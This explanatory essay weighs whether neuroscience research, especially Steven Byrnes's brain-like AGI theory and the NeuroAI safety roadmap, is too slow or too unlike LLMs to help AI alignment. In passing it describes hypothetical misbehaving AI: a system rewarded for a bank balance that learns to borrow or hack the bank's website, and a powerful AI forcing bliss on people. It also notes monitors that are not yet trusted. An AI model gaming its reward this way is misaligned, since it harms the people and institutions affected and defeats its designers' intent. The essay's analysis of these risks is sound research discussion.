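# Is neuroscience too slow and too unlike current AI to help with alignment?

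## What neuroscience is supposed to contribute, and the two objections

Several groups of researchers and funders want to use neuroscience to make advanced AI safe. Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and they mostly cope with surprises, explore safely and cooperate with one another. If scientists could find out how the brain produces these behaviors, engineers might be able to build the same mechanisms into AI. This work is part of NeuroAI, which uses findings or data about brains to build or understand AI, and uses AI to study brains.

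Critics object to giving this work priority because they expect brain research to produce results too late, and they expect those results not to apply to the AI that companies build.

Alignment means getting an AI system to have the goals and behaviour its designers intend. This is hard because a modern system's goals come from training, not from rules engineers write by hand, and training can produce goals the designers did not intend. Today's leading systems are large language models (LLMs), which use a neural network design called the transformer. Developers first train them to predict text, then train them further, often by reinforcement learning.

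In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely. The reward function therefore shapes what the system learns to pursue. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, imagines a programmer who rewards an AI for increasing a bank balance. This works until the AI becomes competent enough to discover that borrowing money, or hacking into the bank's website, also raises the balance.

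### The roadmap and its seven proposals

In November 2024 the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropic funder, published *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long catalogue of ways neuroscience might help. The paper assesses seven main proposals against a framework borrowed from the AI company DeepMind, which divides technical safety into robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (doing what people mean rather than what they literally say) and assurance (checking that a system works as intended).

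| Proposal | In plain terms | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Model how brains see and hear, find out why they are hard to fool, and build the same property into AI | New brain recordings |
| Build embodied digital twins | Train a model on brain activity and behaviour, then give it a simulated body | New brain recordings |
| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from its wiring and its activity | New wiring maps and recordings |
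| Develop better cognitive architectures | Scale up existing mathematical models of how people reason | Theory and software |
| Use brain data to fine-tune AI | Train existing AI models further on brain data, so that they represent the world more as people do | Existing recordings at first, new ones at scale |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out what the brain's learning rewards and penalises | Theory and existing data, with new recordings as a test |
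| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Look inside AI models with techniques developed for brains | Access to AI models |

The last column is inferred from what each proposal involves. Mineault and colleagues' own table includes an eighth idea, an "evolutionary curriculum" that would put an AI through something like the sequence of challenges that shaped animals.

The proposals differ so much because they focus on different levels of description. Neuroscientists often distinguish three, known as Marr's levels: what problem the brain is solving, what procedure it uses, and how its cells carry out that procedure. Inferring loss functions focuses on the problem, and a detailed simulation focuses on the cells. Mineault and colleagues warn that simulating everything is slow and wastes computing power, while a purely abstract model may leave out the detail that makes brains robust. They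 recommend working on all the levels together.

They also address the worry that a faithful copy of the brain would reproduce the human tendencies to wage war, favour one's own kind and fall for manipulation. They propose copying only desirable features, such as the robustness of human perception or the capacity to cooperate. Researchers would need to be able to distinguish these features from the rest, which is a lot to ask of present-day neuroscience.

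### Byrnes's theory and the plan to borrow human social instincts

Byrnes has spent years on something close to the loss-function proposal. He studies what he calls brain-like AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and the brain-like kind would learn and reason by the main principles of the human brain, whether engineers copied those principles or reinvented them. His aim is to prepare for such a system in case someone builds it, and he does not recommend building it.

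His theory divides the brain in two. The learning subsystem, more than 90% of the brain by volume, includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at first and become useful through experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds evolved instincts encoded in the genome. Some act directly. A mouse, for example, runs from an expanding dark shape overhead without first learning that birds are dangerous. Others send reward signals to the learning subsystem, and these signals explain how similar learning machinery can produce a squirrel that buries nuts and a human who craves status. In AI terms, the steering subsystem supplies the brain's reward function.

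This picture has to explain how a fixed instinct can respond to a learned concept. People feel shame when they blunder in front of a colleague they admire. Shame is an innate reaction, but "colleague" is a learned concept, stored in neurons that the genome could not have specified in advance. Byrnes's solution to this problem is the most original part of the theory.

Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits he calls thought assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem shortly before it arrives. It begins with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem, keeps the connections that improve its predictions and weakens the others. Byrnes's *Big picture of motivation* places these predictors in the extended striatum. An essayist sympathetic to the theory reports in the magazine Asterisk that Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of thought assessors,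 including one for goosebumps, one for crying and one for how rewarding a thought is overall.

*A Theory of Laughter* provides the worked example. Byrnes adopts the common view that laughter signals play, as a dog's bow does, and that play is practice for fights, chases and other high-stakes situations. He proposes an innate circuit that triggers laughter when there is some evidence of danger, stronger evidence of safety, and company. Tickling a baby meets these conditions directly, but a joke does not, because the circuit has no access to the meaning of words. However, each laugh also trains the laughter assessor, which gradually comes to respond to whatever patterns in the learning subsystem tend to precede laughing. These patterns grow more abstract as the child's concepts do, until a mild social embarrassment can trigger a reaction that evolved for mock fights.

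The Asterisk essayist calls the theory far from validated in its details. Researchers have found play circuits in tickled rats, and a 2023 study of mice found a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect evolution to have stored elaborate instincts. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send separate teaching signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. These findings fit the division into a learner and a teacher, but they are much weaker evidence for thought assessors in humans, and weaker still for any specific account of how people come to care about each other.

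That last account is the one that matters for AI. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes argues that AGI developers will need to supply a few innate drives, such as curiosity, to get an intelligent system at all, but that kindness and guilt are not among them. His evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths can understand ethics perfectly well without being moved by it. He therefore expects developers in a hurry to skip the social instincts, write whatever reward function gets results, like the one for the bank balance, and end up with a capable system that has no concern for human welfare.

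Byrnes's *Two paths forward* describes the alternative, in which researchers would first work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce compassion, guilt and the sense of fairness. They would then use an edited version as an AGI's reward function, with spite and the lust for power turned down and compassion turned up. Nobody would have specified the AGI's goals, so confidence in it would depend on knowing where those goals came from. Byrnes recommends pursuing this alongside the more usual approach, in which designers decide what an AGI should want and try to instil that directly.

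He acknowledges substantial caveats. Some good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate. Neuroscientists may come to understand only a fifth of the circuitry, though he hopes it would be the most important fifth. An AGI would not grow up in a human body among other people, so the same drives might not produce the same character. A kind upbringing would not make up for missing instincts either, as people who have raised chimpanzees at home have found.

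Byrnes's more recent work concentrates on two drives. One rewards a person when others feel good, and the other rewards a person when others think well of them. He fears that a powerful AI with only the first drive would force bliss on everybody. He hopes the second drive would restrain the AI by producing pride and respect for other people's norms, but he does not yet know how to balance the two.

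### Emulation and stronger human minds

A more literal approach is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce what that brain does. As a safety measure, it is meant to produce software minds with human values as well as human abilities. Researchers would not have to identify which mechanism makes people cooperative, because the copy would include it. Mineault and colleagues therefore treat simulations of the human mind as relevant to robustness, specification and assurance.

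A simulated copy of a brain would be built from a connectome (a map of the brain's neurons and the connections between them), recordings of the neurons in action, and measurements of the electrical and chemical properties of single cells. The copy may behave in ways the original never would if it gets some physical detail wrong or receives inputs that no human ever received. Somebody also has to choose whose brain to copy. Mineault and colleagues mention Gandhi, but do not think even that choice would be straightforward.

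Related proposals would improve living people's brains rather than copy them. They would use neurotechnology, meaning devices that record from the brain or stimulate it, to help people better understand and oversee advanced AI.

### The two objections, premise by premise

The timeline objection concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on something like the scale of the industrial revolution.

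1. Transformative AI will arrive soon.
2. At its present pace, brain research will need longer than that to produce a safety method that AI developers can use.
3. More money and better tools cannot speed the research up enough.
4. A safety method that arrives after transformative AI is of little use.

Brain research therefore does not deserve priority as safety work.

The transfer objection allows that the research might finish on time.

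1. The AI systems that matter for safety will be transformers, trained in much the same way as today's LLMs.
2. Those systems learn, and acquire their goals, by mechanisms unlike the brain's.
3. A finding about brains helps to align an AI system only if the system shares the mechanism in question.

Findings about brains will therefore not help to align the systems that matter.

Each argument fails if any of its premises is false. If a premise is only partly true, the objection lowers the value of the research without removing it. The two objections are also not fully independent. Someone who expects LLMs to grow into AGI within a few years has reason to accept the first premise of both, while someone who thinks AGI will require a different kind of algorithm can doubt both premises.

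The roadmap has drawn few published replies, whether on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum (websites where AI safety researchers hold many of their debates) or elsewhere. The clearest statements of the objections come from people who want the research to go ahead. The roadmap describes the complaint that neuroscience has moved too slowly to affect AI as "common and justified", and responds by calling for faster neuroscience, rejecting the premise that money and tools cannot close the gap. The Asterisk essayist gives both objections some weight, writing that testing Byrnes's ideas would probably take brain-mapping megaprojects and more than a few years, and that if sufficiently large LLMs turn out to be enough, his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety. The essayist also raises a doubt found in neither list, that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not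 carry over to an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

Outright sceptics have mostly made their case in passing. Byrnes reports hearing that AGI built by today's methods will come so soon that no other research programme has a chance. In 2022, when 27 prominent researchers called for a NeuroAI revolution, one commenter replied online that insights from neuroscience had been losing importance in AI for years, while simply scaling up existing systems kept beating expectations. The reply supports the premise that transformers will be the systems that matter, but it was about what makes AI capable and leaves open whether brain research could make transformers safer.

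### Which work is most exposed

The objection that neuroscience is too slow applies most strongly to emulation. Mineault and colleagues, who include detailed simulation among their proposals, judge that solving everything at that level is "likely to be many years out". Partial success is also worth less for emulation than for the other approaches, since simulating half a brain does not give half the safety of a human mind. The transfer objection barely applies, because the emulation is itself the intelligent system and no finding has to be carried over to a transformer. The same is true of strengthening human minds, where the benefit is supposed to come through the people.

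The situation is reversed for Byrnes. His *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) calls LLMs and reinforcement learning agents "profoundly different algorithm classes" and warns against extrapolating from one to the other. He is answering people who are reassured by how well LLMs follow instructions, but the warning applies equally to anyone hoping to use his results on LLMs. His research programme is useful mainly if brain-like AGI gets built, which he expects.

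He is under less direct time pressure, because his deadline is the arrival of brain-like AGI rather than the progress of LLMs. In *Two subsystems* he guesses, without much confidence, that a superintelligent version will arrive in 5 to 25 years. But by his own argument, developers can build such a system without understanding social instincts at all, so the neuroscience needed to build it could easily be finished before the neuroscience needed to make it safe.

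The roadmap's other proposals fall between these positions. Most of both objections don't apply to interpretability work, since researchers can use methods from neuroscience on transformers now, and a method can be useful on a system that works nothing like a brain. Fine-tuning on brain data also works with existing AI models rather than requiring a new kind of AI, but doing it at scale requires recordings that nobody has made yet. Sensory modelling needs new recordings too, and it also depends on the robustness of the brain's perception transferring to a different kind of network.

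## Whether brain research can deliver in time

The timeline objection is strongest when it concerns the speed of progress as well as deadlines. Before brain research could make any AI safer, scientists would have to record or map the relevant part of the brain, work out how it produces the behaviour they care about, and turn that into something an engineer can build. AI companies would then have to test and adopt it. AI is improving much faster than neuroscience and increasingly helps to improve itself, so the time available could shrink while the research is under way.

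### Growth in recording and in computing power

The best numbers for the critics' case are in the roadmap itself. Mineault and colleagues collected published recordings since 1990 and fitted a trend to the number of neurons recorded at once. That number doubled every 5.2 years for electrophysiology, which picks up neurons' electrical signals with electrodes, and every 1.6 years for calcium imaging, which films neurons that light up when they are active. They put the doubling time for AI compute, the processing power that goes into AI, at 6 to 10 months.

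Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, has more recent figures. In October 2026 its *Data Insights* put the doubling time for the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter at nine months. That is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

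Anything that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2^(5/*d*) in five years, which gives the following results if each trend continues.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | 5.2 years | 1.9-fold |
| Neurons recorded by imaging | 1.6 years | 9-fold |
| AI compute (Mineault and colleagues) | 6 to 10 months | 64- to 1,000-fold |
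| AI chip capacity sold each quarter (Epoch AI) | 9 months | 100-fold |
| Training compute for leading language models (Epoch AI) | about 5 months | 3,000-fold |

Mineault and colleagues believe that enough money and coordination could cut the doubling time for electrophysiology to two years. Recordings would then grow nearly sixfold in five years, which is still slower than imaging already grows.

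These ratios are easy to over-read, because counting neurons or chips does not measure progress towards a safety method. Models trained to predict brain activity improve steadily only when researchers multiply the data, so recording nine times as many neurons will not bring nine times the insight. Biologists published the wiring of the 300 or so neurons in the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and they can now record most of those neurons in a living animal. Yet in 2024 Mineault and colleagues still recommended a project to collect every kind of data on the smallest possible organism, to find out how well its structure predicts what its circuits do.

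Scientists may not need to record every neuron. Neurons tend to fire in coordinated patterns, and Mineault and colleagues estimate that about 30 independent patterns capture the worm's measurable neural activity. For zebrafish, the number of patterns is in the hundreds, less than 0.1% of the number of neurons. For mice, the estimates run from about 10,000 to about a million. That range is too wide to determine how many neurons to record.

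Recording a sample of neurons is the only option for now. Mineault and colleagues concede that, on current trends, recording every neuron will not become feasible in time to matter for AI safety. They project that researchers will be able to image 10 million neurons at once by 2035. A human brain has about 86 billion, so even if the number imaged kept doubling every 1.6 years, it would not cover the whole brain until about 2056.

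### How much time there may be

In 2022, advocates of neurotechnology estimated that the tools then in development would need 10 to 20 years to become useful for AI safety, even with a concerted effort. The history of medical devices supports their estimate. Surgeons first tried to restore hearing with implanted electrodes in 1957, and American regulators approved cochlear implants in 1984. Engineers conceived electrode arrays for the cortex around 1980, but by 2022 no company had won approval to sell a brain-computer interface based on them.

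Much of that delay came from clinical trials, regulators and slow uptake by patients. The history is therefore a fair guide to plans for strengthening people's own minds, which mostly depend on brain implants, but a poor one to mapping a mouse brain or working out a reward function.

Prominent AI developers expect AGI well before the end of the 2030s. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in the full sense of the term within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "minimal AGI", which only has to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can. In November 2026, according to Digg, Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of reaching it before 2028.

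Both forecasts come from people whose company is trying to build AGI, and neither is a measurement. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, came closer to a measurement with its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

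The same feedback drives *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the group's milestones. The first is an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering. Much of AI research is software engineering, so this AI speeds up work on its successors, and the process continues until AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In *AI 2027* this takes months rather than decades.

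Adam Marblestone, a co-author of the roadmap, runs the research organisation Convergent Research. In December 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that brain mapping, part of his own work, is "not super practical and relevant" in an AI 2027 scenario. He said the outcome of that scenario, rather than anything he does now, would decide what science looks like ten years later. In that case, AI would overtake the research before anyone could use it.

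Marblestone tentatively expected AGI in around ten years. He had not worked on AI since LLMs took off, and he did not claim strongly that LLMs could not reach AGI. He expected a longer wait partly because of an intuition based on how unlike the brain LLMs look. Even with ten years, he thought the research would need "a really big push", with concerted funding in the low billions of dollars.

### Cheaper brain maps

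The case for such a push depends on connectomes becoming much cheaper. Marblestone told Patel that the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, had put the cost of the first mouse connectome at several billion dollars. E11 Bio, a research group that Convergent Research backs, is working with others in the field to bring the cost down to the low tens of millions.

Most of the cost of mapping a brain comes from checking the map by hand. In the standard method, an electron microscope images brain tissue in slices less than 100 nanometres thick, software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the software's mistakes. Correcting the map of an adult fruit fly's brain took about 33 person-years. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that correcting a mouse brain map would take 300,000 to a million person-years and use more than 97% of the project's budget. Scaling the Wellcome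 figures up by volume, they estimated that mapping a human brain would cost between $20 trillion and $59 trillion.

In the cheaper method, researchers genetically alter neurons so that each makes its own combination of proteins, which serves as a barcode. They then swell the tissue in a gel, so that a light microscope can pick out the neurons' finest branches, and read the barcodes as colours over many rounds of imaging. If two fragments have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron, and software can join them without human help. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that a mouse connectome made this way would cost $7 million, on top of an initial $10 million for equipment.

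That estimate assumes that barcodes eliminate human checking, which was unproven when the roadmap appeared. A year later, Marblestone was still calling the price in the tens of millions a target. The maps of mouse and human cortex listed in the roadmap also cover only about a cubic millimetre each, while a whole human brain is about 1.3 million cubic millimetres.

A human brain is about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, so even at $10 million to $30 million per mouse brain, mapping a whole human brain would cost $10 billion to $30 billion. Marblestone doubts that he needs a whole human brain. He would map only its steering subsystem, along with a whole mouse brain and the brains of several other mammals with different social instincts. Byrnes roughly estimates that the steering subsystem is about 4% of the human brain, so mapping it would cost $400 million to $1.2 billion at the same price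 per unit of volume. This calculation is crude, but it fits Marblestone's view that focused work could make real progress for hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars.

Marblestone expects a connectome to answer at once many basic questions that neuroscientists now approach one experiment at a time, such as how many kinds of dopamine signal there are, or whether the frontal cortex connects to hearing in the same way as to vision. But most connectomes don't record how strong each connection is, and they leave out the rules by which connections change as an animal learns. Money can therefore speed up the mapping, contrary to the objection's third premise, without speeding up the interpretation nearly as much. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues took the optimistic view that a human-scale connectome for under $1 billion could be less than ten years away, which means the early 2030s at best.

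### Whether AI will speed up neuroscience too

Software now does most of the tracing in brain mapping, and better AI may take over the checking too. It could also help neuroscientists search the literature, design experiments and fit models. Biologists already use AI in their research. Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using LLMs, nearly as many as acknowledged using specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

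Using AI doesn't necessarily make neuroscientists faster, though, and nobody seems to have measured a speed-up in neuroscience as METR did at Anthropic. The limited evidence suggests that AI helps most with work done entirely on a computer. The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% to 25% between April and August 2026, and OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Neuroscientists still have to breed animals, prepare tissue and wait for microscopes. At the fastest reported rate for electron microscopy, imaging one human brain within a decade would take about 50,000 microscopes, and better software would not reduce that number.

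AI probably speeds up its own development more than it speeds up brain research, which widens the gap between them. A better approach would be to collect the data that takes a long time to gather now, and let more capable AI analyse it later. Marblestone thinks a world with "connectomes on hard drives" would be better placed when AGI arrives. But this requires a period when AI can make sense of a brain and developers are still willing to wait for the results.

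Byrnes doubts that brain-like AI will allow such a period, because he expects that any version able to do useful alignment research could invent superintelligence even more easily. He also doesn't expect LLMs to do that research first. In 2025 he predicted that they would remain productivity tools, like search engines and programming software. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with that prediction.

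### Work that needs no new recordings

Some of the research, such as the interpretability work, can start without new data. Researchers can also start fine-tuning AI models on brain data from public archives, which hold around 100,000 hours of recordings. But these recordings are less varied than the total suggests. In one of the main archives, ten datasets supply more than 94% of the recording time for single neurons, and most of those datasets come from zebrafish and mice.

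Byrnes is the best test of this reply, since he works almost entirely from published papers. By the end of 2024 he had a sketch of the circuits that might produce compassion and norm-following, and he judged that more neuroscience would bring diminishing returns. He spent 2025 trying to turn the sketch into a way of aligning AGI, and found this much harder. He could usually find existing experiments relevant to a question about the brain, but he had nothing comparable to check his alignment ideas against, because brain-like AGI doesn't exist.

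At the end of the year he thought that both his plan to borrow human social instincts and his alternative of instilling chosen goals directly had severe, possibly unsolvable problems. His main worry about the instincts was that they may produce decent behaviour only in a mind that runs at human speed, among other people, where nobody can overpower everyone else. He did not yet know what an AGI with something like those instincts would do and left the question for 2026.

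Byrnes reached the alignment problem without waiting for a connectome, so it seems doubtful that brain research is too slow for his programme. But he then got stuck on a step that better microscopes would not obviously shorten. His experience also raises some doubt about Marblestone's plan to use expensive brain maps to help test a theory, because Byrnes already considers that theory good enough to work from. The maps would be worth much more if the theory is wrong, since his alignment work would then rest on a mistake.

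Byrnes also expects a "neuroscience overhang", in which some 100,000 existing papers let researchers fill in the details quickly once they understand in broad outline how the brain works things out. He uses the overhang to explain why brain-like AI could become dangerous so fast. He expects at most two years, and possibly no gap at all, between the point where it still looks irrelevant to AGI and the arrival of superintelligence. The existing papers might speed up safety research too, but they would help the people building the system at least as much. Byrnes concludes that the safety work has to be finished before brain-like AI looks impressive, so nobody can know the deadline in advance.

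### Hedging against a slower arrival

A funder who doesn't know when AGI will arrive can still back slow research, because it may be useful if AGI comes late, but its value depends on how likely that is. Legg's estimate leaves a 35% chance that even minimal AGI comes in 2028 or later, but a ten-year programme that starts now would finish at the end of 2036. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving after that should value the programme's final results at a tenth of what they would be worth if certain to be in time. Useful results along the way would raise the programme's value. Neglect of the area would also raise it, and Byrnes thinks the brain-like scenario gets far less attention from safety researchers than LLMs do.

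Anthropic's interpretability team, by contrast, decided to put less effort into explaining neural networks completely and more into safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey announced the change in December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools, though the team does not yet trust them as a main line of defence.

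Interpretability researchers can read every connection in a model, change any of them and run the model again, whereas neuroscientists have noisy recordings of a fraction of the brain's cells and few ways to intervene. If a full explanation of an artificial network would take too long to wait for, a full explanation of the brain seems unlikely to arrive sooner.

Marblestone answered that he wanted only to describe the brain as engineers describe an LLM, by its architecture, its learning rule and what it is trained to do, without tracing how it arrives at each thought. Patel objected that engineers know these things about LLMs because they built them, whereas neuroscientists would have to infer them from the wiring. Marblestone replied that a connectome would at least rule out many of the candidates. His goal is more modest than the one Anthropic's team has moved away from, and more plausible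 for a ten-year programme.

The two choices are also compatible. Anthropic is among the companies closest to AGI, and its interpretability team can put a new tool to use within months. Most people who build microscopes or study the hypothalamus could not switch to interpretability, so funding them to cover the slower scenarios takes few researchers away from work on the urgent ones, although it may take money away from that work.

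## Whether findings about the brain would apply to the AI that gets built

The objection that brain findings won't transfer to AI assumes that the AI that matters will be an LLM and that LLMs can take little from brains. Someone who expects a different kind of AI could still doubt the research, because human social instincts might fail in a machine even if it learned the way a brain does. Researchers have years of results on what LLMs can do and a few small experiments that put brain findings into existing networks, but only arguments about how these instincts would work in an AGI.

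### Will AGI be an LLM?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training method behind chatbots, replied online to the 27 researchers in 2022. He argued that most people in AI had long believed AGI needed new ideas, and had often looked to neuroscience for them, but that this belief was losing ground as scaling exceeded the expectations of almost all sceptics. DeepMind had gradually stopped talking prominently about neuroscience, which he thought was because neuroscience had contributed little to the company's main results. He also cited a survey in which about 17% of language-processing researchers thought scaling could solve practically any problem. He thought the figure had probably been below 5% before 2018.

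His opponent pointed out that the call's signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and other people with the power to steer research. In the same survey, 60% of respondents still expected linguistics or cognitive science to inspire one of the top five results of 2030. Christiano answered that 27 people holding a view doesn't show that the view is spreading, and that researchers who call for a revival are admitting that their approach has fallen out of favour. The trend he described was about the insights neuroscience had already supplied, and he allowed that much finer measurements of brains might yield a different kind of insight over the coming decades.

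Byrnes made the opposite forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance treat LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, and he thinks they are wrong. In his view, LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human text, so they quickly reach what humans already know but then have no good way to go further. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with nobody to imitate, using a learning algorithm that has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple and much more powerful learning algorithm remains to be discovered, and guesses that it could train a human-level AI on something like a single gaming graphics card.

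The brain is proof that such an algorithm exists, but not that LLMs can't reach the same abilities by another route. Byrnes stated as a belief that they can't, and said he would not argue for it there. He has since said more in a March 2026 post titled *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* and in an interview the month before. In the interview, he imagined millions of LLMs spending thousands of years in a sealed box with no new data, and doubted that they would build up new fields of knowledge as humanity did. They could write notes to themselves, but most of an LLM's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers set during training. If the LLMs retrained themselves on their own conclusions, he expected them to lock in their mistakes and get steadily worse.

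A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* raised a good objection, citing Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and machine learning and has written that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that several designs quite different from the transformer roughly match its performance without clearly beating it, which suggests that scale matters more than the choice of algorithm. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how the cortex works. He argues that dozens of theories disagree about what its layers do, and that a correct and complete theory would run as a program that could do what people do, whereas existing simulations are toy models.

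If Millidge is right, the transfer objection is also weaker, because its second premise is that LLMs learn by mechanisms unlike the brain's, and he thinks the two have a good deal in common. Another commenter, who had modelled the basal ganglia (deep structures involved in choosing actions), expected AGI to be an LLM with some extra parts. The commenter's reasoning was that the cortex and the transformer both build predictive models of the world, and that LLMs lack the structures beneath the cortex. Byrnes's research would apply best to that kind of hybrid, since the added parts would include the ones he studies. Byrnes disagrees with this prediction because he thinks the important secret lies in the cortex.

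A different objection is that if his doubts about LLMs are right, the urgency should go too, because the success of LLMs is the main reason people expect AGI soon. The objection adds that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. Another commenter replied that computing power has only recently become cheap enough for many groups to experiment at the scale of a human lifetime. By one estimate, a person's brain performs very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations while growing up and learning. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 by 2030. The commenter put the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% if progress on LLMs fizzles, which is high enough to worry about, though ten-year brain projects would probably have time to finish.

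Scott Alexander argued for a shorter wait in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *T* years should last about *T* more. In the law's simplest form, the chance that the next advance takes more than *t* years is *T*/(*T* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, so the chance of something as big is 25% within about five years. Alexander treats these waits as upper limits, since the number of AI researchers is growing fast and AI is starting to help. He also expects companies to have alternatives ready if scaling stalls, and enough computing power to train them immediately.

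The same formula gives a 47% chance that an advance as big as the transformer takes more than ten years, and 62% for one as big as deep learning. Alexander's argument is a good reason not to relax about AGI, but slow research could still have plenty of time to become useful. The argument also doesn't establish what the new paradigm would look like. Several of Byrnes's readers pointed out that brain-like AI is one option among many, so his programme depends on LLMs falling short and something close to the brain replacing them.

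### The 2026 record

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that people would find out "quite soon" whether LLMs could reach superintelligence. Most results since then have been evidence against his view.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

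ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. Leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. By November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. This result matters more for the dispute than most benchmark results because Byrnes says that LLMs struggle most with what their training data doesn't cover.

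*Foom & Doom 1* used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as an example of something that stays unsolved for a long time despite a million-dollar prize, just as the brain's algorithm might. In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the hypothesis. This is the most awkward case for his prediction that LLMs would remain mere productivity tools, because it shows that AI can help with a problem of this kind.

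He had already changed how he describes the limit. In the February interview he said that "plateau" had been the wrong word, since chess engines keep getting better at chess without becoming brains, and that if forced to guess earlier, he would have underestimated what LLMs could do. He now predicts a permanent gap in LLMs' ability to keep working things out over months and years, building each new idea on the last. In the comments on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, a July 2026 post, he admitted that it is tricky to turn this into predictions about what future LLMs will do.

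In the same comments, he wrote that mathematicians could absorb that summer's AI results quickly because the results used existing concepts. He contrasted this with the 200 years mathematicians took to build modern number theory, and with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours. By that standard, the Riemann proof counts against his forecast only if it introduced a substantial body of new ideas. The distinction is fair, but it also means that almost no single achievement could disprove his forecast.

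Byrnes's bar for AGI is easier to check. The AI must write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. No AI is known to have done this. An agent that completes 41% of freelance projects fails at most of them, even though a human set up each one. One commenter objected that most humans couldn't meet the bar either, but Byrnes compares AI with what people can do as a group, and groups of people do found such companies unaided.

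LLMs don't have to meet this standard to be the systems that matter for safety. Byrnes concedes that they might be able to cause a catastrophe without the missing ability, and he encourages other people to work on that risk. The first premise of the transfer objection is therefore stronger than it was in 2022. It would hold even if he is right that LLMs lack this ability, provided that they transform the world before anyone finds the algorithm he expects.

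### What could carry over to an LLM

In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone concedes that Byrnes's model has little relevance if LLMs are enough. However, he also thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals. Engineers choose training signals for LLMs too, so a discovery about which signals produce a considerate mind could in principle be useful whatever the architecture.

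How useful findings about the brain would be depends on how much of an LLM's character comes from reward. In the July post, Byrnes argues that very little of it does so far. Companies now train LLMs by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model may write thousands of words before it learns whether its answer was right, whereas it learns something from every word when it imitates human text. Byrnes estimates that even if reinforcement learning took half of the computing power, it might supply only 0.01% of the information that goes into the model. The fairly decent behaviour of LLMs would then come mostly from human writing, and developers would not have needed to understand the hypothalamus to produce it.

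A reader replied that the small share may be the part that matters. Facts about the world take up a lot of information, but goals and habits of reasoning may take up very little, and those are what reinforcement learning changes. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much reinforcement learning a model can undergo before it stops behaving decently. Byrnes called the reader's view reasonable. He also expects that an LLM able to learn without limit would have to rely on reward or planning to choose what to learn, and would become more ruthless as a result. If that happened, research on reward functions would become more relevant to LLMs, but researchers would still have to show that the brain's reward function is a good model for theirs.

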